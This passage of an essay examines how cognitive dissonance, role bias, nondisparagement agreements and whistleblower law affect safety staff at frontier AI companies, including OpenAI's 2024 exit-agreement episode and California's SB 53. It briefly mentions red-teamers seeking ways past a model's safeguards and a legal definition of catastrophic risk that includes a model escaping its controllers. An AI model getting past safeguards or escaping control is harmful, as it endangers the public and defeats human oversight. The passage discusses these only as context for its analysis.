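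*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated one of these experiments. The original, from 1983, had ten people in each group. The replication recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries, and 3,822 remained in the main analysis. A third group, also free to refuse, wrote about other policies that the university might look into.

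| Average rating | Essay against own view, free to refuse | Essay against own view, told to write | Essay on other policies, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the unpopular policy afterwards (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support since an earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

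Freedom to refuse had at most a very small effect on opinions, given the margin of error around the observed gap of −0.03 standard deviations. Writing against their own view shifted students' opinions by 0.26 standard deviations compared with writing the neutral essay, or about half a point on a nine-point scale. They remained firmly against the policy.

The results supported the theory's claim that arguing for something one disbelieves is uncomfortable and moves one's opinion slightly towards it, but not its claim that people must feel responsible for their choice before this happens. Vaidis and colleagues also did not find that discomfort drove the change. Students who felt more conflicted ended up supporting the policy less, though the study was not designed to test that link. The researchers could not rule out a simpler explanation, that anyone who spends five minutes thinking up reasons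 for a policy will find some of them persuasive.

Critics pointed out that students in the told-to-write group rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so they may have felt responsible too. Sleegers and colleagues replied that nine earlier studies had reported even higher freedom in that group and still claimed to find the effect. *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, a reanalysis of the same data, found that among students who wrote against their own view, those who felt freer changed their views more. Sleegers and colleagues noted that this is only a correlation. Students with strong opinions might both feel less free and change less. Sleegers and colleagues also stressed that they had tested one design, not the whole theory. Their experiment did not vary payment, so the one-dollar result still rests largely on small studies.

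The largest test found no sign that volunteers rationalise more than conscripts, although the later form of dissonance theory implies that they do. It therefore gives no reason to distrust safety staff for having chosen their jobs. The result that held up applies instead to employees who often have to make the company's case. A researcher who explains to every job candidate why a careful company should build dangerous AI is repeatedly doing what the essay writers did.

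### Taking a side

Employees also have a role, and economists have used a mock lawsuit to study how roles affect judgement. In the case, a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Students worked in pairs, one on each side, and both read the same 27 pages of evidence. Before negotiating, each student guessed what a real judge had awarded and said what would be fair. The plaintiffs' guesses averaged almost twice the defendants'.

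In a 1995 version, half the pairs learned their roles before reading the evidence and half only afterwards. The lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) explain that it should be easier for people to read evidence in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate they have already made. Pairs who knew their roles first settled less often. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, concluded from this line of work that people judge fairness in their own favour because they weigh information selectively. When Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, they found a substantially smaller effect in the same direction, and one of their statistical analyses gave much more weight to the possibility of no effect.

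If the effect is real, it matters when an employee formed her view of AI risk. A researcher who read the arguments before anyone offered her a job is like a student who read the case before she had a side, whereas one who learned about the subject in her company's induction course is like a student who already had one.

An assigned role can quickly bias people's judgment. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) used a classroom exercise in which 391 law students argued a real insider-trading case. The students in each group of three were randomly assigned to be the government's lawyer, the defendant's lawyer or the judge. Within 40 minutes of getting their roles, more than half of the government's lawyers predicted that the government would win, compared with less than a fifth of the defendant's lawyers. The judges fell in between. Reminding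 some students that they were now neutral observers had no detectable effect.

The bias was not larger among students who had held their roles for five days. This is mildly reassuring about employees who have held theirs for years, although the five-day students also had different reading material.

One remedy worked in the lawsuit experiment. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, asked about half of 49 pairs of business students to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. Only 4 per cent of these pairs failed to settle, against 35 per cent of the others, and the average gap between the two sides' predictions was $4,676 rather than $21,783. In the team's earlier work, telling people about the bias did not help. Participants expected their opponent to show it but thought themselves immune.

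A company could copy the exercise at a launch meeting. The head of research would write down the best reasons for giving the evaluator her six weeks, and the evaluator would write down the best reasons for releasing the model after nine days. Her worried note in an internal file doesn't count as doing the exercise, because it listed the weaknesses in his case, not her own.

### Mice, markets and shared decisions

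In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested whether people would let a real mouse be killed for money. The mice were healthy but surplus to a laboratory's needs, and would have been gassed if nobody intervened. Each of 124 people chose between ten euros and saving one mouse, and 46 per cent took the money. In another condition, a seller in charge of a mouse bargained with a buyer over how to split twenty euros, and the mouse died if they agreed a price. Of 36 sellers, 72 per cent accepted ten euros or less. In a larger market with nine sellers and seven buyers, 76 per cent of 54 sellers did.

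Falk and Szech suggested that a market divides the guilt between two parties, shows each of them that others are trading, and draws their attention to the price. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir disputed this explanation in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2023). Falk and Szech's traders had faced the decision over several rounds, while people choosing alone had faced it once. People who chose alone repeatedly also became less reluctant, so repetition may explain the result better than trading does. This explanation is more worrying for safety staff, because a company launches one model after another and asks for a signature each time.

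Falk, Szech and Thomas Neuber then studied shared decisions in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020). People in groups of eight chose at the same time between taking money and saving mice, and all eight mice died if even one person took the money. Significantly more people took it than when each person decided alone about one mouse. A second experiment with charity donations gave the same result, and the effect grew when people played again. The main driver was how likely people thought their own choice was to decide the outcome.

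That belief is powerful because a refusal saves the mice only if the other seven people also refuse. If each of them takes the money 46 per cent of the time, as people did alone, the chance that all seven refuse is 0.54⁷, or about 1.3 per cent. Refusing therefore saves about a tenth of a mouse on average, compared with one mouse for a person deciding alone. At the same rate, at least one of the eight people takes the money 99 per cent of the time and all eight mice die, whereas eight people deciding separately would kill three or four.

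A group member who takes the money because refusing would be pointless need not be deceiving herself, since she is about right on how little refusing would change and is using the replaceability argument correctly. The experiment shows that people act on this argument when it's available, and that the result can be worse for everyone who cares about the mice.

A group's decision rule matters more than its members' character. If all eight people had to agree before any mouse died, a single refusal would save all the mice. A company could write its launch rules the same way, so that any evaluator could stop a release by not signing. No evaluator could then say that her signature made no difference.

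### Good deeds as a licence

Moral licensing is the idea that doing something good makes people feel freer to do something bad afterwards. In *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (2001), Benoît Monin and Dale Miller found that men who were first given the chance to reject blatantly sexist statements were later more willing to say that a job suited a man better. By analogy, a researcher who has spent a month fixing a dangerous flaw might feel entitled to let the next one pass, and an employee might treat having a safety job as permission to stop asking what the company is doing.

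The evidence for moral licensing has weakened over time. Irene Blanken, Niels van de Ven and Marcel Zeelenberg pooled 91 studies with 7,397 participants in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (2015) and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, which inflates the average. Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott corrected for this in *Has the Evidence for Moral Licensing Been Inflated by Publication Bias?* (2019). One method of correction gave 0.18 and another gave −0.05, which is close to zero. This evidence is too weak to support the accusation that safety staff use their work to ease their consciences.

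### Moral disengagement

The psychologist Albert Bandura thought that most people have moral standards and switch them off when they do harm. *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999) describes eight ways people do this. The sentences in the last column are invented.

| Mechanism | How it works | What an employee might say |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Presents the harm as serving a good cause | "If we don't get there first, someone worse will." |
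| Euphemistic labelling | Gives it a harmless name | "We shipped with some residual risk." |
| Advantageous comparison | Sets it beside something worse | "Our rival's testers only got four days." |
| Displacement of responsibility | Assigns it to those in authority | "The launch decision is made above my level." |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Spreads it over a group | "Forty people worked on that safety report." |
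| Distortion of consequences | Ignores or plays down the damage | "None of our models has hurt anyone." |
| Dehumanisation | Strips the victims of human qualities | "It's 0.01 per cent of traffic." |
| Attribution of blame | Makes the victims responsible | "Anyone who follows advice like that was asking for it." |

Most of these sentences could be true. The rival's testers may have had four days, and the evaluator's manager makes the launch decision. The race argument has the form of a moral justification whether or not it is sound. Bandura's list helps a person notice when she is making an excuse, but good reasons often sound the same as excuses.

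In *Why Employees Do Bad Things* (2012), Celia Moore and colleagues turned the list into a questionnaire for working adults, with one statement for each of the eight mechanisms. One statement is, in effect, that padding one's own credentials is hardly a sin when others misrepresent themselves so grossly. People with higher scores reported more unethical conduct of their own and were more likely to choose fraud in a business scenario. Their supervisors and co-workers also reported more misconduct by them.

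The clearest evidence on the strength of such links comes from research on children, where there are many more studies. Gianluca Gini, Tiziana Pozzoli and Shelley Hymel pooled 27 samples with 17,776 young people in *Moral Disengagement Among Children and Youth* (2014) and found a correlation of 0.28 between moral disengagement and aggressive behaviour. That is about as strong as the link between potentially morally injurious events and PTSD symptoms. A company that screened its staff using a correlation of that size would wrongly suspect many people. The adult questionnaire also includes questions about petty dishonesty, and an engineer who would never pad an expense claim may still reason badly about a launch.

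### One employee's reasons

All of these effects are averages over groups, and most are small. In the tuition essay experiment, a student who had argued for higher fees would be more favourable to them than one who had written about something else in about 57 of 100 random pairings, compared with 50 by chance. One student's opinion therefore couldn't reliably show which essay she had written. It is even harder for an outsider who hears a safety researcher defend her job to judge whether the job changed her views, because he doesn't know what she thought before she took it.

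The experiments also worked because the experimenter assigned people to sides, whereas safety staff choose theirs. Spamann made this point about practising lawyers, who tend to believe in their own cases but may have picked cases they already believed in. If a researcher accepted the race argument as a student and joined an AI company because of it, the job cannot have caused the belief. Agreement between most staff and their employer is therefore weak evidence of rationalising, since people who disagreed would mostly have applied elsewhere or left.

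The same mechanisms affect people who resign. A researcher who gave up $750,000 in unvested shares has a strong motive to think that the company was reckless, because otherwise she gave up the money for nothing. If she then writes a long post about her reasons, she spends days producing arguments for one side. Vaidis and colleagues avoided using an essay supporting the student's own view as their comparison because writing one may strengthen that view.

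*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied debaters at international competitions. Although the organisers assigned sides at random, experienced debaters came to believe the facts that suited their side and grew more confident in its position. Hearing the other side's arguments for an hour did not remove the effect, and neither did a tenfold increase in the reward for accuracy, although the shifts were smaller than in laboratory studies. Critics with a public stance are in a similar position, except that campaigners usually choose their side and argue for it for years.

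Friends also affect how people interpret evidence. Babcock and colleagues recount a 1954 study in which Princeton and Dartmouth students watched the same rough football game between their universities and counted the fouls. Each group saw fewer fouls by its own team. A safety researcher who spends her evenings with colleagues and one who spends them with people campaigning for a halt to AI development may read the same system card differently. Both can also use Bandura's mechanisms. "At least I'm not building it" is an advantageous comparison, and someone who calls engineers monsters has dehumanised them.

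None of this means that anyone's belief is false. In Spamann's exercise, the two groups of lawyers made predictions so far apart that at least one group had to be wrong on average, but the gap could not show which. Some students came to believe in their randomly assigned side for bad reasons but were still right.

Bias reduces how much an outsider can learn from someone's opinion. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that a researcher is right or wrong to stay. If 90 per cent of researchers would endorse staying when it was right and only 10 per cent when it was wrong, hearing her endorse it should raise his estimate that she is right from 50 to 90 per cent. If pressure at work means that 70 per cent would endorse it even when it was wrong, his estimate should rise only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or 56 per cent. If 90 per cent would endorse it either way, his estimate should stay at 50 per cent.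 Her endorsement doesn't lower his estimate in any of these cases, and the same calculation applies to a former colleague who says that leaving was right. He can judge her reasons separately, because he can check an argument or a test result without knowing why she believes it.

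## What contracts and laws let staff say

An outsider may learn little from a researcher's praise for her employer, because she may be biased or may have promised not to criticise it. Contracts determine most of what safety staff can say about their work. Whistleblower laws, which protect people from punishment for reporting wrongdoing, override those contracts in a few situations.

### Secrets, criticism and shares

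Employees at frontier AI companies, as at most technology companies, agree to a confidentiality obligation when they join, and it continues after they leave. It covers the length of the evaluator's testing, nine days, because her company never published it. Some of this secrecy also protects the public, since details of how to get past a model's safeguards would help criminals.

A nondisparagement agreement goes further and forbids even criticism based entirely on public facts. A former evaluator bound by one could not write that her old employer's published safety report looks thin, although any stranger could. If people ask her about the report and she says nothing, they may think she approves of it.

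Equity makes both promises expensive to break. A safety researcher may have most of her wealth in shares of a private company, which she can usually sell only when the company arranges a sale. If the company can cancel her shares or exclude her from the sale, she has to weigh each public remark against her family's savings. She may also start to doubt her own motives, because she can't easily tell whether she is keeping quiet out of discretion or for the money.

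Shares can discourage criticism even without such a clause. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2026) that he had about $700,000 in shares he could not legally sell until the company had listed and a lock-up had ended. He had just posted that the frontier labs were overvalued, and if investors believed him, his shares would lose value. Jacob Coxon had no such stake in Anthropic because he left two months before any of his shares there vested, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, but he still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

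### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned, and hardly any former employees would discuss why. Piper (2024) reported a reason in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*. OpenAI's exit agreement barred departing staff from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

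In a general release, someone normally gives up legal claims, but OpenAI's version also contained the nondisparagement terms. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post that traced the agreements back to at least 2017, signers took on unlimited personal liability for any later damage to the company's finances or reputation.

Days later, Vox published more of the paperwork. A separation letter gave departing staff 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their vested units, OpenAI's form of equity. In two cases the exit documents expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to review them, a company representative restated the deadline. Another who wanted more time was told that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity".

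Most people gave in. After one former employee refused to sign and found a lawyer, the company stopped saying that it could cancel his units and warned instead that he would be ineligible for future tender offers, the occasional events at which staff could sell their units. He would still have owned his units but would have had no obvious way to sell them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, also refused. TIME put the equity at stake at about $2 million, and he thought it was probably at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He said he wanted to be able to criticise the company in future, though he was not yet sure what he would say or whether the sacrifice was worth it. He was still bound by the confidentiality obligation he had accepted on joining.

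The company reversed its position within a week of Piper's article. On 18 May its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, writing that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop" and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then found his signature on incorporation documents from April 2023 that gave the company wide powers over former employees' equity. The chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who had signed the separation letter, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

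On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from nondisparagement terms "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported. Kokotajlo was therefore no longer at risk of losing his units. Vox noted that the company had not promised never to exclude critics from share sales. A spokesperson said that former employees had always been eligible to sell and that OpenAI did not expect this to change.

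Nobody has shown that OpenAI ever took anyone's vested equity, but the threat of losing it led some employees to promise never to criticise the company. They did so to keep pay they had already earned, and then could not tell friends why they had gone quiet. For someone who joined because of the company's safety mission, this comes close to the betrayal by a legitimate authority that Jonathan Shay described, though no study has examined how it affected these employees.

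In July, lawyers for one or more anonymous whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to investigate OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) reports their main allegations, that the company's agreements prohibited staff from telling the SEC about securities violations and made them waive the rewards the SEC pays to whistleblowers. An SEC rule forbids companies from impeding such reports. The company's reversal in May had dealt mainly with a different problem, staff's freedom to criticise it in public. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to OpenAI about the agreements and cited a press report that its safety team had rushed tests of GPT-4o to meet a launch date in May.

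### Anthropic's agreements and the Right to Warn

Anthropic had also routinely put nondisparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in 2024. He said it had never tied them to vested equity and had been removing them since 1 June because they conflicted with its mission. The difference from OpenAI matters morally as well as legally. Severance is extra money, so a person who turns it down is no worse off than before, whereas OpenAI's staff risked losing equity they already owned.

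McCandlish wrote that anyone who had signed a nondisparagement agreement was free to say so, and regretted that some agreements had been unclear about this. A reader replied that the agreements he had seen clearly forbade signers to mention them. McCandlish then said that everyone could now discuss having signed, whatever their agreement had required. But he added that Anthropic would continue to honour its existing nondisparagement obligations, for example under mutual agreements, so some former employees might be able to say that they had signed but not what they thought of the company.

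On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter addressed to AI companies. All four current OpenAI employees among them signed anonymously. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to act, and that whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of illegal acts, while many AI risks were not yet regulated. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

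1. No agreement may prohibit criticism over risks, and no company may punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits.
2. Staff should have a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. Staff may raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Companies will not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

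The fourth principle is the most demanding for a company, since it lets an employee decide that the process has failed and that the public needs to know a secret. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, people should use it first. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, the signatory William Saunders distinguished trade secrets, which could help another organisation replicate a system, from other confidential information such as internal discussions. The evaluator's nine days clearly belong to the second kind. A test result that reveals how to make a model help with a pathogen is harder to classify, because publishing it could both warn people and help an attacker.

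### The law in December 2026

No single law protects everyone at a frontier company who wants to report a danger. The main laws differ in whom they cover and what those people may report.

| Law | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | What is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with power to investigate or correct the problem | Contractors, outside evaluators, and disclosures to the press |
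| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | Breaches of the law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues with power to investigate | Dangers that break no law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a federal bill) | Current and former employees, and contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | Outside evaluators, breaches of state law, public disclosure |
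| EU Whistleblower Directive | Anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors and former staff | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The company, the authorities and, in some cases, the public | Dangers that break no EU law |
| US securities rules | Anyone reporting to the SEC, and employees of listed companies | Securities violations and fraud on shareholders | The SEC and, at listed companies, also managers, Congress and other federal agencies | Dangers that do not involve deceiving investors |
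| US labour law | Employees who are not supervisors | Pay and working conditions | Colleagues, the labour board and, within limits, the public | Most dangers to outsiders |

*California SB 53* (2025) applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its controllers.

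*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, finds that the law, read literally, does not cover an employee who warns the government of a risk to 49 people. Nor does it cover warnings about a cyberattack that a person directs with a model's help, whatever its scale. The term "covered employee" is also unclear. It might include anyone working on information security or only the team that studies catastrophic risks, and a court may have to decide. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments.

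SB 53 is stronger once an employee has to prove retaliation. She must show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, and the company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. The burden of proof matters because outsiders can seldom tell why someone lost a job. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes an OpenAI safety executive whom the company fired in January, within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with it. SB 53 might not have helped her, since concerns like hers are unlikely to meet its definition of catastrophic risk.

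The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much about every eleven minutes. The main deterrent is a lawsuit, in which the employee can seek damages and, while the case continues, a court order.

The federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover more people, but Congress had not passed it by the autumn of 2026. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced it in May 2025, and the National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for it in October 2026. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), supporters of the bill criticise the condition that a company must have failed "to appropriately respond" to a danger. An employer could argue that almost any response, such as a meeting or a memo, was appropriate.

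They also want the bill to mention equity. The bill offers a dismissed employee double back pay, so a researcher on $300,000 who is out of work for a year could claim $600,000. If she also lost $750,000 in unvested shares, like the researcher in the earlier example, it is uncertain whether a court would include them. The bill also doesn't protect an employee's visa, and a foreign researcher may have more to fear from losing the right to stay in the country than from losing her salary.

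European law gives whistleblowers more ways to speak. Since August 2026, the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. A person who reports to the authorities and sees no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases, may go to the press. She may go straight to the press if she reasonably believes the danger to the public is imminent. She is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if she had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. The directive also protects relatives who might face retaliation over a report, which LawAI thinks would matter in the San Francisco area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI. An employee in San Francisco would still probably have to fight her dismissal under American law.

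The SEC's rule against impeding reports to the agency applies to private companies as well as listed ones. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects employees of listed companies from retaliation if they report shareholder fraud, and Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company listed in November 2026. These laws matter for safety staff because a company that exaggerates its testing to the public may also be misleading its investors. The National Labor Relations Act protects a tester who joins colleagues in complaining about working through the night, but probably not one who complains that the model endangers the public.

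Several states have also opened their own reporting channels. In September 2026, New York's attorney general urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a portal that accepts anonymous complaints (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). LawAI notes that New York's whistleblower law covers significant danger to even one person, which makes it broader than California's in that respect.

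### What companies publish

In October 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which includes an anonymous hotline and states that employees have the right to go to government agencies. In that month's version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for handling dangerous models, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy. It also promised that no nondisparagement clause would prevent anyone from raising safety concerns or from disclosing the clause itself.

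SB 53 has since made part of this mandatory. A large company must have a reasonable process for covered employees to report anonymously, update the person who reported every month, and share reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It must tell covered employees about their rights but need not publish its reporting policy. From January 2027, the California attorney general must produce an annual report, which will give the public a little anonymised information about the reports received.

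A published policy shows that a reporting channel exists, but not whether staff trust it. Few reports could mean that staff have few concerns or that they expect to suffer for raising them.

### The evaluator speaks

Suppose the evaluator works in California for a company large enough that all of SB 53 applies. After the launch, she wants to say that her company promised six weeks of testing and gave her nine days. No law requires six weeks, so her protection depends on what else she can show.

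Her best evidence may be in the company's publications. SB 53 requires a large company to follow its published safety framework and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If the framework promises the long tests before any release, the company broke the law by launching without them. If its launch report described the tests as finished, that may be a second violation. But if the framework promises only "appropriate testing", she probably has no violation to report.

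She could still report a danger, but a danger is harder to establish. The model scored below the company's threshold on the short tests, and the long tests had barely begun. She knows that nobody checked whether copies of the model could carry out an attack by themselves, but that is different from having reasonable cause to believe that they could.

She first tells a friend on the testing team. This is unlikely to breach confidentiality, since the friend works on the same tests and already knows most of it. But SB 53 protects reports to a colleague only if that colleague has authority to investigate or correct the problem, and her friend doesn't. Labour law might protect a conversation about the hours they had to work. SB 53 would protect a report to the head of research's boss if she reasonably believes there was a violation or a catastrophic danger.

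She can reach the board through the anonymous process. Anyone covered can use it if they have a good-faith concern, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause, which is a higher standard. LawAI points out that an employee could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under that section if the company punished her. She could easily be identified, because only a few people knew about both the promise and the nine days. The board might not see her report for three months, and the model would be on sale throughout. She could write to a director at once. A director probably counts as someone with authority over her, though the law does not mention directors as recipients.

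Reporting to the state attorney general is the best-protected step outside the company. The company can't enforce a contract that stops her from doing so, and California's public records law exempts reports by covered employees, so nobody can get hers through a records request. If the company broke its framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. LawAI found no clear mandate for the attorney general to intervene if the company only tested less than she thought wise. She could also write to the SEC if the company told investors it had completed tests that it skipped. In each case she would have to explain why she signed the launch form.

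An employee takes a much greater risk by talking to a journalist. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to the press, and the federal bill as written would not either. Her confidentiality obligation still applies, so the company could dismiss her and perhaps sue. Even if the journalist leaves out her name, the company can narrow down the source by listing everyone who knew. If she worked in the EU and had already reported a breach of the AI Act to the authorities without result, the EU Whistleblower Directive could protect her disclosure to the journalist.

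Posting the story under her own name carries the same legal risk, and the company wouldn't need to look for the source. If she never signed a nondisparagement agreement, she could instead resign and write that she thinks the company tests its models too little. Readers would reasonably ask how she knows, but she could not mention the nine days in reply.

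## Interviews and surveys of people who work on AI

The evaluator could also tell her story to an academic, who would change her name and publish her account among twenty others. She would still break her confidentiality obligation if she mentioned the nine days, but her company would find it much harder to trace her. Thousands of people who build or check AI have given researchers anonymous interviews. They usually work on fairness, privacy or transparency at technology companies in general. No known survey has asked safety staff at frontier companies about guilt, trust in their leaders or willingness to report a danger.

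### Objecting at a technology company

Two studies from 2023 describe a pattern that later research kept finding. In *It's about power*, David Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers about their ethical concerns and interviewed 21. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether the engineer's whole industry should exist. Even engineers with considerable bargaining power often could not get their concerns resolved, because their position was insecure or their employer had reasons to carry on. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed people responsible for bringing ethics into AI products. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around launches, and took a personal risk when they raised problems. Ali's interviewees are more like the evaluator than Widder's are, since they too had to ask product teams to slow down.

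*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI, published between 2019 and August 2025. "Responsible AI" here includes safety, fairness, privacy and similar concerns. Interviews were used in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants, and only two studies included a controlled experiment. More than 120 mention that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than building and releasing AI. Participants had to fit their tests into schedules set by product teams, and leaders pushed back when a check would cost money or delay a launch.

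The figure of 120 is a count of papers, and a paper may mention the problem because only a handful of interviewees did. People with a grievance are probably also more willing to be interviewed. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had written papers that qualified for inclusion, so the review partly covered their own work. Still, it would be odd for so many teams to hear the same complaint over six years if it had no basis.

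Some of the strain is overwork. Deng and colleagues cite six studies in which understaffing drove people to burnout because they kept taking on work outside their own jobs. Hiring more people would fix much of that. But the paper also cites eleven studies in which participants said a shortage of time and staff kept them from doing the work as well as they thought they should. Some feared that their documentation had become box-ticking, or that their tests were ethics washing, close to what Ellen called safety-washing. Even a well-rested person can have this second complaint, which comes close to Jameton's moral distress because she knows what a proper test would look like but doesn't have time to run it.

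Frontier safety staff may face milder shortages than these participants did. Start-ups gave responsible AI work less support than large companies with dedicated teams did, and frontier companies have dedicated teams and pay them well. But the harms that safety staff fear are much larger and harder to demonstrate. A fairness specialist can often show a manager which people the product is harming today.

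For her doctoral dissertation, *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed AI practitioners for 45 to 75 minutes each about bias in AI systems. Several said they were exhausted from arguing for fairness in companies that reward speed, a problem she had not set out to study and called "ethical fatigue". One participant, an AI architect, was tired of raising fairness in meetings that always ended with performance targets and deadlines. Another said, "You end up being the conscience in the room, and that gets heavy." Women and people from racial minorities described more of this strain, because colleagues expected them to speak for everyone not represented on the team.

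Malone-Gawu explained the fatigue as cognitive dissonance that eventually leads people to disengage, resign or rationalise. She interviewed each person only once, so her study cannot show that sequence. The sample is also small, and its size is unclear. She gives it as nine people, but her table lists ten and one passage mentions eleven. They included founders, consultants and data scientists, found through professional networks and referrals, and she describes none of them as safety staff at a frontier company. One participant gave a contrary account of a workplace where the team had built ethics checks into its normal development cycle. If the fatigue comes from having to raise the same point at every meeting, a fixed checkpoint removes part of the cause. The evaluator's six weeks would have been such a checkpoint if the head of research had written them into the launch rules.

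People who build AI don't necessarily feel moral injury or complicity. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, interviewed 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. The group found four things hard to think through, including who is responsible for AI's effects on society, and one of its main debates was whether to speed AI up or slow it down. The participants worked across the whole field, and the last interviews took place three years ago, which is a long time in AI.

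In a podcast interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in June 2026, the journalist Jasmine Sun described differing motives among the people building the most advanced models. They include real optimism about what AI will do for humanity, and techno-determinism, the belief that the technology will arrive whatever any one person does. This belief applies the replaceability argument to the whole industry, and someone who sincerely holds it has little reason to feel complicit. We can't tell from a reporter's impressions how many safety staff accept it.

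### Testers who play the attacker

Red-teamers try to make a model produce something harmful before a real attacker does. Their work overlaps with the evaluator's, and it is the only work on AI for which anyone has made a sustained argument based on moral injury. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes how a tester takes on the outlook of, for instance, a white supremacist, including coded language, and looks for a way past the model's safeguards. When she succeeds, she has to read the output, record how she got it and how much damage it could do, and then start again.

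Pendse and colleagues call red-teaming "interactional labor" and think it is worse in one respect than the work of content moderators, because red-teamers help make the disturbing material they see, while moderators review what other people have posted on social media. They compare red-teamers with soldiers who have killed and with actors who play patients for medical students. Soldiers who have killed have more symptoms of PTSD than other veterans, even after researchers account for how much violence each group saw, and some actors began to have the symptoms of the patients they were playing.

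Pendse and colleagues argue that red-teaming can be distressing even for people who know they are hurting nobody. Their evidence is a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman whenever she got a memory question wrong. Participants showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she didn't exist. The effect was weaker, but still there, when she communicated only by text. This is good evidence of discomfort during the session, but weak evidence that anyone would still be ashamed a year later, which is what moral injury requires.

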